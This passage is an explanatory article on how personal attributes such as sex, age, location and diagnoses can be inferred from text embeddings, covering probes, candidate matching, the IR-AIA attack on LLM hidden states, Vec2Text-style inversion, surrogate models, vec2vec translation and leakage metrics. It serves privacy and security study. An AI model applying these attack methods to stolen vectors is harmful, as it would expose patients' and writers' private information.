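# Inferring sex, age, location and diagnoses from text embeddings, and measuring how much leaks

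## What is a text embedding, and how can it reveal something about a person?

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model calculates from a piece of text. Software can compare these vectors instead of the words themselves, which lets a search engine find a document about heart attacks when somebody types "myocardial infarction". Other programs use embeddings to sort complaints, spot duplicate questions or recommend articles. Someone who has only the numbers can often work out facts about the person who wrote the text, or the person it describes, such as their sex, age, location or illnesses. This is possible even though people can't read the numbers, which may make them seem safer to store than the text. Privacy researchers call such facts attributes, and use the term attribute inference for predicting them from a vector without seeing the text.

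### From text to a single vector

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that each token's vector takes in information from the tokens around it in these layers, so "discharge" ends up with different numbers in a hospital note and in a note about a car battery. These internal vectors are called hidden states. A page of text has several hundred of them, and a last step reduces them to one vector. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) gives two common ways to do this. One keeps only the hidden state of the last token, and the other averages the hidden states of all the tokens to produce a pooled vector.

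Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "chest pain overnight" has three tokens, with hidden states (1, 6), (2, 4) and (6, 2). They add up to (9, 12), and dividing by three gives the pooled vector (3, 4). Suppose the model turns "pressure in my chest since midnight" into (4, 3) and "renew parking permit" into (4, −3).

The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. We compute it by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two lengths. For the two chest texts, the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. For "chest pain overnight" and the parking permit, the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the similarity is 0. Cosine similarity ranges from 1, for vectors that point the same way, to −1, for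 vectors that point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes no similarity. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) notes that it is standard practice to scale every embedding to length 1 before using it.

The two chest texts land close together because the model was trained to place them that way. *Text2Token* (2025) describes contrastive learning as the dominant training method. The model is given a text, a partner that belongs with it and at least one other text that does not. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) sets out the simplest form of the penalty for one such triple: −log(exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))), where s⁺ is the text's cosine similarity to its partner and s⁻ is its similarity to the other text. With the invented vectors above, s⁺ = 0.96 and s⁻ = 0, so the penalty is about 0.32. If the model had put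 the parking permit near the chest pain and the other chest text at a right angle, the penalty would have been about 1.28. Training adjusts the model over a great many examples to lower the penalty.

That formula does not separate what a text is about from who wrote it. Song and Raghunathan describe training pairs made of a sentence and the next sentence in the same document, or a message and its reply. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, but they usually also share an author, a dialect and punctuation habits, and a model can lower its penalty by picking up on any of these. This is probably part of why Song and Raghunathan could tell authors apart from such vectors with only 10 to 50 labelled sentences each. Vectors can reveal a diagnosis more directly, because a hospital's search tool has to place notes about heart failure near one another, so its vectors must carry some trace of the illness.

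### Who holds the vectors

Most stored embeddings are kept in vector databases, which are built to find the nearest neighbours of a given vector quickly. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common use, a program embeds a user's question, fetches the stored passages whose vectors are closest, and gives them to a language model to answer from. The database's owner may make the vectors with its own model or get them from an outside embedding service. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) examines an arrangement in which the company that runs the database also controls the embedding model, so it can embed any text it likes for comparison.

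Some systems share embeddings so that they don't have to share the text. Song and Raghunathan describe systems that compute the embedding on the user's own device and send only the result to a service provider. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how vectors can also be shared less deliberately inside organisations. A hospital may use a language model to summarise patient notes and restrict access to the notes, while the software around the model logs one vector per request to watch for faults, or passes hidden states to a separate search or audit component. These by-products can have looser access rules than the notes, so an analyst, auditor or outside vendor could be allowed to see the vectors but not the text. Liu and colleagues present this as a risk of how such systems are built, and do not assume that every system shares its vectors externally.

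Security specialists already treat these stores as a target. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, includes access to sensitive information among the dangers. The 2026 edition kept the category, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### Stated and unstated attributes

A hospital record might contain this invented line: "72-year-old male with type 2 diabetes, admitted from a care home in Leeds with chest pain." The line gives the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and location. These are stated attributes, so anyone who recovers them from the vector has recovered information that was in the text.

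Consider this invented forum post: "Third time this week the chemist has been out of my levothyroxine. Did the school run in the rain for nothing." The writer doesn't state their sex, age, location or diagnosis, but a reader would still guess at most of them. "Chemist" and "school run" sound British, someone doing the school run is probably a parent between thirty and fifty, and levothyroxine is the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid, which is more common in women. Any of these guesses could be wrong, since the writer might be a grandfather in Melbourne. A model that has learnt the same associations from millions of texts can leave traces of them in the vector.

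The two cases call for different protection. A hospital can delete "72-year-old male" from a record before embedding it, and the vector will then carry no trace of those words. Deleting words helps much less with the forum post, where the clues are the substance of the message. Deletion may not be enough for the hospital record either, because a later mention of an enlarged prostate would still imply that the patient is male. Experiments can also fail to separate stated from implied information. Liu and colleagues tested whether vectors of clinical notes revealed the patient's recorded race. They kept the database's race field out of the model's input, but that step alone does not rule out that a doctor mentioned race in the note itself.

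### Three kinds of attack, and what the attacker needs

Attribute inference differs from inversion, which means reconstructing the words of a text from its vector. Inversion of short texts now works against commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) exactly reconstructed nearly half of a set of short health-related instructions from one such model's vectors. An attacker who inverts the hospital line gets the stated age and sex. But inversion can fail where attribute inference succeeds, because an attacker may be able to tell that a note concerns an elderly man without recovering any of its sentences. And an attacker who inverted the forum post perfectly would still have to guess about the thyroid.

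In membership inference, an attacker instead tries to determine whether a particular text was in the model's training data, so the people at risk are those who wrote that data. Song and Raghunathan found some leakage of this kind too, though less than from their other attacks.

What an attacker can achieve depends on what they have:

- the vector alone, which is a string of meaningless numbers until they can relate it to some model's way of arranging texts;
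- query access to the model, meaning that they can embed any text they choose and see where it lands (with the model's internal parameters in hand as well, they can also trace how each number arises);
- labelled examples, that is, vectors or texts from other people whose sex, age or diagnosis they already know, from which to train a classifier;
- a list of candidate values, such as the fifty commonest diagnoses, which turns an open question into a multiple-choice one.

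An attacker who can query the embedding model can turn any collection of labelled texts into labelled vectors. If they also have a list of candidate diagnoses, they can embed sentences such as "the patient has asthma" and "the patient has diabetes" and see which lies nearest the target. Keeping the model private does not rule out an attack, since *Transform Before You Query* cites two inversion methods from 2025 that still extracted information when the owner ran the embedding model locally.

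Researchers differ on how many labelled examples to allow the attacker. Song and Raghunathan concentrate on 10 to 50 per class, arguing that with plenty of labels the task is ordinary machine learning rather than an attack. That is a reasonable way to define a hard research problem, but the distinction makes little difference to the patient. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely record demographic details in structured fields, and that partial disclosures or links to other records could also supply labels. Someone who has labels for thousands of patients can train a good classifier and use it to infer the missing label of another patient from that patient's embedding.

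No public report appears to document anyone inferring personal attributes from embeddings outside research. The closest recent event is a break-in at Qdrant, a German company whose vector database many AI applications use. Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, reported on 6 December that in late November intruders had used stolen credentials to gain administrative access to part of the company's cloud and had obtained further credentials for the systems that run customers' databases. Nobody has established that they took any customer's data. *Security maintenance* (2026), a notice on Qdrant's status page, announced urgent work in one region the same day without mentioning an intrusion. Even a confirmed theft might not involve inference. Antipov notes that such databases can store the original passages and other details beside the vectors,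 and a thief could read those passages directly, so inference matters most when someone has deliberately kept the text out of the database.

### Why a guess can count as disclosure

An organisation that shares only vectors might say that it has disclosed nothing, since it has passed on no names and no words. European data-protection guidance has long taken a wider view. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), the work of the EU's advisory body on privacy at the time, holds that identifying someone involves more than finding a name or address. It sets three tests for data that claim to be anonymous:

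- singling out: can someone isolate the records that belong to one individual?
- linkability: can someone connect two records about the same person, in one database or across two?
- inference: can someone deduce an attribute's value from other values "with significant probability"?

The opinion's examples are tables of records, but its tests also apply to vectors. If a hospital stores one vector per discharge summary, hardly any two will be identical, so each one isolates a single patient's record. Two notes about the same long illness will tend to have similar vectors, which helps an outsider link them across databases. The third test describes attribute inference almost exactly, with the numbers in the vector as the "other values".

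Taken literally, though, the third test is too broad, since anyone can deduce with significant probability that a 72-year-old has some grey hair. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, addresses this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would replace the 2014 opinion. The draft went out for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, an inference counts against treating data as anonymous only if it is "specific and meaningful". It must concern an identified or identifiable individual, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and rely on the data in question, not on general knowledge or facts about the population.

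The Board suggests checking the last condition by preparing the data once with the person's records and once without them, then comparing how well the inference works. If it works equally well both times, it came from knowledge about people in general. Suppose an insurer trains a classifier on thousands of strangers' vectors and applies it to the vector of one patient's notes. The patterns in the classifier are general knowledge, but a prediction that the patient has kidney disease is not if the insurer needed that patient's vector to make it. If the insurer already knew that the patient was 72 and diabetic, and would have guessed kidney disease anyway, the vector added nothing to the prediction.

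Two other conditions in the draft matter for vectors. First, an inference has to be reliable enough to act on. The EDPB gives the example of a method that gets one employee's salary right but offers no way to tell whose, and does not count it as a violation. Second, the inference has to be about an identifiable person. "Woman, forties, thyroid condition" does not identify anyone if the vector comes with no other information, though an inferred sex, age band and town can together fit only one person when none of them would alone. Whether someone is identifiable therefore depends heavily on what else the holder knows. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. For example, a file of vectors that is anonymous to a stranger might be personal data for an insurer with a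 customer list.

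## How does an attacker read an attribute out of a vector?

Suppose an insurer has the vector of a patient's notes and wants to know whether the patient has kidney disease. It could train a classifier on the vectors of other patients, compare the vector with the vectors of disease names, or reconstruct the notes and read them. Without access to the model that made the vector, it would first have to imitate that model or translate the vector into the form another model uses. Some of these methods are poorly suited to inferring facts that the text doesn't state.

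### Training a probe on labelled vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a vector. The attacker trains it on labelled vectors from the model that produced the target vector, then runs it on the target. To get those labelled vectors, the attacker needs either labelled examples and query access to the model, or a set of vectors that are already labelled.

A common choice of classifier is logistic regression. For an attribute with two values, it computes a probability p as follows:

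p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the vector, w is a list with one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The expression w · x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a note is about a woman, and training has produced the weights (1.5, −0.5) and the constant −1. The note's vector is (2, 1). The sum is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe predicts "woman" with probability p = 0.82.

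Training sets the weights by repeated correction. Suppose (2, 1) were a training example from a male patient. The right answer would be 0, so the error would be 0 − 0.82 = −0.82. Training would move each weight by a small fraction of the error times the matching number in the vector. With a fraction of 0.1, the weights become (1.34, −0.58) and the constant becomes −1.08, and the same vector now scores 0.73. After many such corrections, the weights approach the values that best separate the two groups. An attribute with more values, such as an age band, gets one set of weights per value, and the probe picks the value with the highest score.

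The formula doesn't require the text to mention the patient's sex. The weights can respond to traces of a prostate examination, a pregnancy or a habit of phrasing, and the attacker doesn't need to know which.

Song and Raghunathan's authorship experiment was an early test of whether a probe can recover unstated information, since a sentence from a novel rarely includes its author's name. They trained embedding models on 40 million sentences from half of a collection of 14,000 books, and picked between 100 and 800 authors from the other half. They trained the probe on 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author and tested it on 250 other sentences from each. An attribution counted as correct if the true author was among the probe's five best guesses, which would happen by chance 5% of the time with 100 authors and about 0.6% of the time with 800. Probes on the contrastively trained embeddings were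 between 1.5 and 3 times as accurate as earlier methods, which included a neural network trained on the sentences themselves.

Song and Raghunathan argue that contrastive training favours this kind of leakage because it pulls together the vectors of neighbouring sentences, which usually share an author. The vectors are therefore already partly grouped by author, and an attacker needs only a few labels to identify the groups. To test the argument, they ran the same probe on embeddings from Skip-thought, which was trained to generate the sentences around a given sentence, and InferSent, which was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The probe did worse on both than on the contrastive models in every setting.

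This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because the models also differed in design. The experiment doesn't separate an author's style from the character names and places that recur through a novel. The contrastive models were also tiny by current standards (one had three layers), so the exact margins are weak evidence about today's embeddings.

An attacker can also probe for information that a text states outright. In the same year Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect whether a text contained a particular keyword. The method is the same as for authorship, except that each label records whether a word is present. *How to keep text private?* (2022), a review, gives the example of a clinical note in which the keyword is the body part that a disease affects. Pan and colleagues also recovered pieces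 of texts with a fixed format, such as genome sequences. Song and Raghunathan noted that an attacker who can assume such a format will recover more.

### Comparing the vector with a list of candidates

An attacker without labelled examples can use matching, which means embedding each candidate value and choosing the one whose embedding is nearest the target vector by cosine similarity. This requires query access to the embedding model, and the candidates must include the right answer.

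*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on single vectors of hospital records, using 8,192 records, 2,673 disease descriptions and five embedding models. Depending on the model, the ten descriptions nearest to a record's vector included at least one of that record's disease labels for 76% to 100% of records. This scoring is generous because the attacker gets ten guesses, and a patient with many illnesses gives more chances for a match. The labels came from MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text, so a label means only that the record mentioned the disease.

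Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, applied matching to a different target, the hidden states of a large language model split across several computers. Each computer runs a few layers and passes the hidden states on to the next. In their attack, IR-AIA, the attacker runs one of these computers honestly but wants to learn about the user. The attacker sees one vector for every token of the user's text, which is much more than a single vector for the whole text.

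Simple matching fails on these hidden states because they nearly all point in the same direction. Suppose vectors of three numbers all have a large first number that has nothing to do with meaning. A word in the text has the vector (20, 1, 0), the candidate "amoxicillin" has (10, 2, 0) and the candidate "ibuprofen" has (20, 0, 1). The word's cosine similarity is 0.989 with amoxicillin and 0.998 with ibuprofen, so ibuprofen is the closer match. Without the first number, the word becomes (1, 0), amoxicillin (2, 0) and ibuprofen (0, 1). The similarity is then 1 with amoxicillin and 0 with ibuprofen, so amoxicillin is the closer match.

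IR-AIA finds such dominant directions in the token vectors of each text and removes them, strongest first. To decide when to stop, it measures how evenly the remaining vectors spread over the d available directions, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ measures how far the vectors extend along one direction. PR ranges from 1, when the vectors all lie along a single direction, to d, when they extend equally along every direction. IR-AIA rescales PR to a score between 0 and 1 and stops once the score passes a threshold, which Lyu and colleagues set at 0.1 for two GPT models and 0.02 for a Qwen model. If no removal reaches the threshold, the attack uses the removal with the best score.

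A second difficulty is that models often split names into pieces. "Amoxicillin" becomes "Am", "oxic" and "illin", none of which resembles the drug. IR-AIA therefore averages the candidate's token vectors and slides a window of the same length along the text. At each position, it averages the token vectors in the window and measures how similar the two averages are. The candidate's score is its highest similarity at any position, and IR-AIA picks the candidate with the highest score.

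Lyu and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, the share of texts for which the highest-ranked candidate is right. It reached 0.997 for drug names in prescription claims and 0.980 for reviewers' countries in airline reviews. Both tests had only ten candidates, so guessing would score about 0.10. Accuracy also varied widely with the layer under attack. Halfway through the Qwen model, it was 0.232 for countries. Without the step that removes the dominant directions, the best results fell to between 0.10 and 0.15. Leaving out the sliding window made little difference for countries but lowered accuracy on drug names by between 0.07 and 0.42.

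These figures don't apply to a vector database that stores one vector per text. The prescription claims were about 500 tokens long on average, so the three tokens of "amoxicillin" would contribute about 0.6% of a pooled vector, and the window would have no separate token vectors to slide over. IR-AIA also always returns the highest-scoring candidate on its list, even if the patient takes a drug that isn't on it.

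### Reconstructing the text and reading it

Inversion needs neither labels nor a list of values. In practice, the attacker trains a language model to write the text from its vector, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and there are too many to embed each one and look for a match. To make the training data, the attacker embeds ordinary texts with the target's model. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that embedding five million short documents through OpenAI's service cost $35 at the time.

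*Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) presents the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), which tries to reconstruct a sentence from its vector in a single attempt. It feeds the vector to a GPT-2 language model in place of the first word. GPT-2 then writes the sentence one token at a time, basing each token on the vector and the tokens before it. Earlier inversion methods produced an unordered set of words, which can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". GEIA produces sentences, but it has no later step to correct errors such as writing "64-year-old" where the original had "72-year-old".

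Vec2Text, the method of Morris and colleagues, adds a way to check and revise:

1. A first model writes a guess from the target vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that made the target.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a revised text.
4. The attacker embeds the revision, and the cycle repeats for up to 50 rounds.

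Suppose the original is "72-year-old male with chest pain" and the first guess is "elderly man with pain in his chest". The guess has the right meaning, so its vector is close to the target but not identical. The corrector was trained on many such differences, along with the texts that produced them, and may have learnt that this one indicates an exact age. The next guess might be "74-year-old male with chest pain", and the one after that might have the right number. The strongest version of the attack uses beam search, in which the program keeps several guesses at each round and continues with those whose vectors are nearest the target.

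The share of texts that Vec2Text recovered word for word shows how much of its success comes from the later rounds:

| Texts and embedding model | First guess | After 50 rounds | After 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 32 tokens, GTR | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| Web passages, about 32 tokens, OpenAI ada-002 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| Web passages, about 81 tokens, OpenAI ada-002 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

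A GEIA-type GPT-2 decoder recovered none of the Wikipedia texts exactly, though it got roughly half of the words. Vec2Text's main weakness is length. As the bottom row shows, it rarely recovers an 81-token text (a short paragraph) exactly, although its reconstructions still share most of their words with the originals. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got similar scores after one round of correction. Its BLEU scores, which measure overlapping word sequences on a 100-point scale, were 49.4 for GTR (originally 50.7) and 40.8 for OpenAI's model (originally 44.1).

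Re-embedding also gives the attacker some idea of whether the attack has worked. Two different texts almost never have identical vectors, so a guess whose cosine similarity to the target is exactly 1 is almost certainly the original. A guess with a similarity slightly below 1 may still contain errors. Morris and colleagues tried Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes to which other researchers had added invented names. The average similarity was 0.98, and the attack recovered 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the extracts came back word for word. In one of the others, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson".

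A fluent reconstruction can also contain details that were not in the vector. A language model trained on hospital notes may write "male" after "72-year-old" because the two often appear together in its training data, and it would be right about half the time if it wrote "male" every time. To separate such guesses from information leaked by the vector, *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) measures how much more likely the attacker's model is to produce the original words with the vector than without it.

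Work since 2025 has reduced the resources needed for inversion and extended it to newer models. Elaasar and Lopes used a retrained Vec2Text to reconstruct health-related questions to a chatbot, each 60 to 80 characters long. It reconstructed 47.4% of them exactly from OpenAI's embedding model, 31.6% from one of Mistral's and 14.8% from the older GTR. The GTR figure doesn't contradict the 92% in the table, because Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds, no beam search and a different kind of text. The questions often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to reconstruct. Training the attack for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered personal attributes.

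*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) removes the re-embedding step. Its model starts with every position in the text blank, then fills in and revises all of them together over eight passes, guided by the vector each time. On 32-token texts, it got 81.3% of tokens right. The attacker still has to query the embedding model to make training data, but not during the attack, so query limits give less protection.

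Other researchers have developed attacks that don't need a specially trained inversion model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes two, ZSInvert and Zero2Text, in which an ordinary language model proposes texts and the attacker keeps those whose vectors come closest to the target. The attacker needs the target vector and query access.

Inversion is easier still when the attacker has one vector per token. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructed users' prompts from the hidden states that computers exchange when they run a model together, the same situation that IR-AIA exploits. Two of its three attacks recovered more than 90% of the text, and the third, which assumes a more restricted attacker, usually recovered more than half.

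If the reconstructed text doesn't state the attribute, a language model can guess it from the text. Li and colleagues pointed out that attribute inference can follow inversion in this way. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that Staab and colleagues tested such guessing on intact text. Given the comments of 520 Reddit users, GPT-4 inferred attributes such as age, sex, location and income, and its first guess was right 84.6% of the time. An attacker who starts from vectors would probably do worse, because inversion works best on a sentence or two and can garble the word that revealed the attribute, while Reddit users leave many comments, some of which may state the answer outright.

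### Working without the embedding model

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can use the target's embedding model, or at least has labelled vectors from it. Someone who steals a database may not know which model made its vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider can sometimes identify the model by using the search system normally. The attacker needs a list of possible models and a copy of the documents that the system searches, which may be public. They send a query, note which documents come back, and run the same query over their own copy with each model on the list. They then rule out any model that returns a different set of documents. Odd queries, such as strings of random letters or bare instructions like "Short answer only", separate the models well.

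If the model is commercially available, the attacker can buy access and proceed as before, but a private model requires another approach.

#### Imitating the model

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, consider an attacker who can't query the model but has a few thousand texts and their vectors, for example from a partial leak. The attacker uses these pairs to build a surrogate that imitates the hidden model. The surrogate consists of a public embedding model followed by a linear layer. Training adjusts the linear layer so that the surrogate's vector for each text is close to the real one, and any two texts are about as similar to each other under the surrogate as under the hidden model.

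With the surrogate, the attacker can embed as much other text as they like and train a GEIA-style decoder on the results. The surrogate's vectors always differ slightly from real ones, so a decoder trained on them might fail on real vectors. To reduce this risk, Huang and colleagues train another network to distinguish the two kinds of vector, and train the surrogate to produce vectors that this network mistakes for real ones.

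Huang and colleagues tested the attack on the opening sentences of intensive-care notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, it recovered 98.84% of ages, 99.47% of sexes and 79.07% of diseases. A decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone recovered 7.79%, 94.73% and 19.35%. The surrogate greatly improved recovery of ages and diseases but added little for sex, which has only two common values. The sentences stated all three attributes and followed a formula ("59 year-old male with a history of..."), which makes them easier for a decoder to reconstruct. The researchers acknowledge that the method works less well on longer sentences.

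The attack works better when more pairs have leaked. In tests on general text, an attacker with 2,000 pairs reached about half the performance of an attack that used the real model, and an attacker with 8,000 reached more than 70% of it. The choice of public model hardly mattered, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which model they are imitating.

#### Translating between vector spaces

Jha and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker has only vectors, with no leaked texts and no way to query the hidden model. The attacker does know what language the texts are in and can freely use another embedding model. The method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the form that this second model would have produced.

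Both models place related texts close together, so the pattern of distances between texts is similar even though the individual numbers in the two models' vectors have nothing to do with each other. In the same way, two maps of a country with different grids show the same arrangement of towns. With enough towns, someone could line up the maps without reading any names.

vec2vec learns the alignment with a neural network that converts vectors from either model into a shared intermediate form and back out into either model's form. Since there are no pairs to learn from, training relies on indirect requirements:

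- translated vectors should look like genuine ones to another network that tries to tell them apart;
- a vector that goes into the shared form and back to its own model should come out unchanged;
- a vector translated to the other model and back again should also return to where it started;
- texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million text passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. It then matched a translated vector to the right text out of 8,192 at least 82% of the time for every pair of the five text models in the main test. In a trial with one pair of models, 50,000 vectors from the hidden model worked almost as well as a million, but with 10,000 the rate fell to 1%. An attacker who stole only a few hundred vectors therefore couldn't train the translator.

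To see whether attributes survive translation, they applied matching to the translated vectors and compared the results with two baselines. The naive baseline leaves the vectors untranslated and treats them as if they already came from the attacker's model. The ideal baseline uses vectors and candidate values from one and the same model, which this attacker doesn't have. One test asked for a tweet's topic out of 19, with one guess. The other was the disease test on hospital records, with ten guesses. Three of the five models share the same base network, BERT, and the results depend heavily on whether both models in a pair belong to that group:

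| Test and pair of models | vec2vec | Naive baseline | Ideal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet topics, different base networks | 0.24–0.37 | 0.04–0.22 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Tweet topics, both built on BERT | 0.26–0.38 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.28–0.34 |
| Diseases, different base networks | 0.09–0.36 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Diseases, both built on BERT | 0.36–0.90 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |

On tweets, translated vectors did about as well as vectors from the attacker's own model, but matching found the right topic for only about three tweets in ten, even under ideal conditions.

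The hospital records are the harder test, since vec2vec was trained on questions and Wikipedia passages. Between models with different base networks, it averaged about 0.20 and the naive baseline about 0.09, so translation roughly doubled the success rate but left it far below the ideal. Between two BERT-based models, the naive baseline, which skips translation, won in all six cases, apparently because their vector spaces are already so similar that translating only adds errors. The highest vec2vec score on diseases, 0.90, comes from one of these pairs, where the naive baseline scored 0.98. An attacker who doesn't know which model produced the vectors, and has no labelled records to test on, can't easily tell whether to translate them.

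Jha and colleagues also inverted translated vectors of 50 corporate emails. A language model judged that the reconstructions revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of embedding models, but the standard was low. For an email about an expense report awaiting approval, the reconstruction began "The upcoming expense statement from".

Translation has since become much faster. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's vectors into clusters, finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities among them, and uses the pairs to compute a linear map from one space to the other. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, where vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor, and it needs only tens of thousands of texts. It matched the right text at least 96% of the time for every pair of models, but both sets of vectors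 came from the same collection of texts. Dar did not test inferring attributes from the translated vectors, or translating text as unlike the training data as hospital records.

### Which methods reach unstated attributes

A probe is the most direct way to infer an unstated attribute, because the labels alone determine what it learns to predict. If notes about women differ from notes about men in any way that the vectors preserve, a probe will learn that difference given enough labelled examples. This also makes a probe's success hard to interpret, since one that predicts sex from hospital notes may only have detected the word "male".

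Matching depends on how close the text is to the name of the value. It suits stated attributes, and it may work for an unstated one when the subject of the text is close enough. The forum post about levothyroxine, for example, probably lies nearer to "thyroid disease" than to "asthma". Matching is much less suited to the writer's sex or age, because the vector for "woman" lies near texts about women, and a woman's complaint about her pharmacy isn't about women. IR-AIA is narrower still, since it searches for the candidate word among the tokens of the text. Although a topic isn't a fact about a person, the tweet topics in the vec2vec experiments are the closest these tests come to matching unstated information, because a tweet about a football match needn't contain the word "sports".

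Inversion reveals an unstated attribute only if a person or a language model then infers it from the recovered words. Unlike a probe, this approach needs no labelled vectors. But inversion gets worse with more text, even though more text improves guesses about the writer. The surrogate attack of Huang and colleagues has the same limits because it also ends in a decoder.

Vec2vec only translates vectors into a space where the attacker can use other methods, so it doesn't favour either kind of attribute. An attacker could train a probe for sex or age on labelled texts embedded with their own model, then run it on translated vectors from a stolen database. If that worked, it would expose unstated attributes without access to the hidden model. Jha and colleagues tested matching and inversion on translated vectors but not probes, and the losses on hospital records suggest that translation may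 remove finer details.

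## How is a leakage rate measured, and against what baseline?

Researchers measure leakage in two main ways. For inversion, they usually count how many sensitive words from the original texts reappear in the attacker's reconstructions. For probes and matching, they count how often the attacker names the right value. Either figure means little without a baseline. For example, a probe that gets the patient's sex right 70% of the time has learnt a lot from the vectors if half the patients are women, but if 70% are women, it could get the same score by always answering "female".

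### Counting recovered words

Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, tested a defence by counting words. They ran a program over the original texts to find sensitive words such as ages, sexes and diseases. They then reconstructed each text from its vector and computed the share of those words that reappeared, which is the token-match leakage:

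Leakage = (1/T) × Σᵢ Σ_{t in Cᵢ} 1[t appears in ŝᵢ]

Cᵢ is the set of sensitive words in text i, and ŝᵢ is the attacker's reconstruction of it. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the word appears in the reconstruction and 0 if it doesn't. T is the total number of sensitive words in all texts. If 200 notes contain 500 sensitive words and 350 of them reappear, the leakage is 70%.

For the patient's sex in hospital notes, Tsai and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 88% on unprotected vectors and 28% after adding noise by their own method. The rate can fall below the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss because a garbled reconstruction may not mention a sex at all.

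Suppose that out of 100 reconstructions, 28 name the right sex, 12 name the wrong one and 60 name neither. An attacker who accepts the stated sex and tosses a coin for the other 60 gets 28 + 30 = 58 right on average. Now suppose that 28 name the right sex, 28 name the wrong one and 44 name neither. The same strategy gets 28 + 22 = 50 right on average, which is no better than chance. Token-match leakage is 28% in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to report the wrong answers too, or make the attacker choose a sex for every note.

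Exact matching also misses rewordings. One of Tsai and colleagues' sample notes mentions coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. They count their defence as successful on this note because the reconstruction lacks the word "coronary", even though it describes a man with a heart attack and congestive heart disease. The formula can also overstate leakage. It doesn't penalise wrong words, so a reconstruction containing both "male" and "female" would always match. It would also count "chest pain" as recovered if the original note said that the patient had none.

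Tsai and colleagues also report the attacker's confidence, which is the average probability that the attacker's model gives to the true sensitive words:

Confidence = (1/T) × Σᵢ Σ_{t in Cᵢ} P(t | vector i)

If the model gives "male" a probability of 0.45 and "patient" 0.50, it will probably write "patient". The word "male" then adds nothing to leakage but adds 0.45 to the sum for confidence, so the two measures can differ. On one collection of general sentences, the heaviest noise that Tsai and colleagues tried cut leakage from 22% to 0.3%, but confidence only from 36% to 18%. Someone who could read the model's probabilities might still learn something from those vectors. But a language model gives common words a fair probability even without a vector, so part of the 18% may not come from the vectors.

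### Scoring predictions

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, 600 about women and 400 about men, and a probe correctly labels 450 of the notes about women and 250 of the notes about men. Its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, is 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%.

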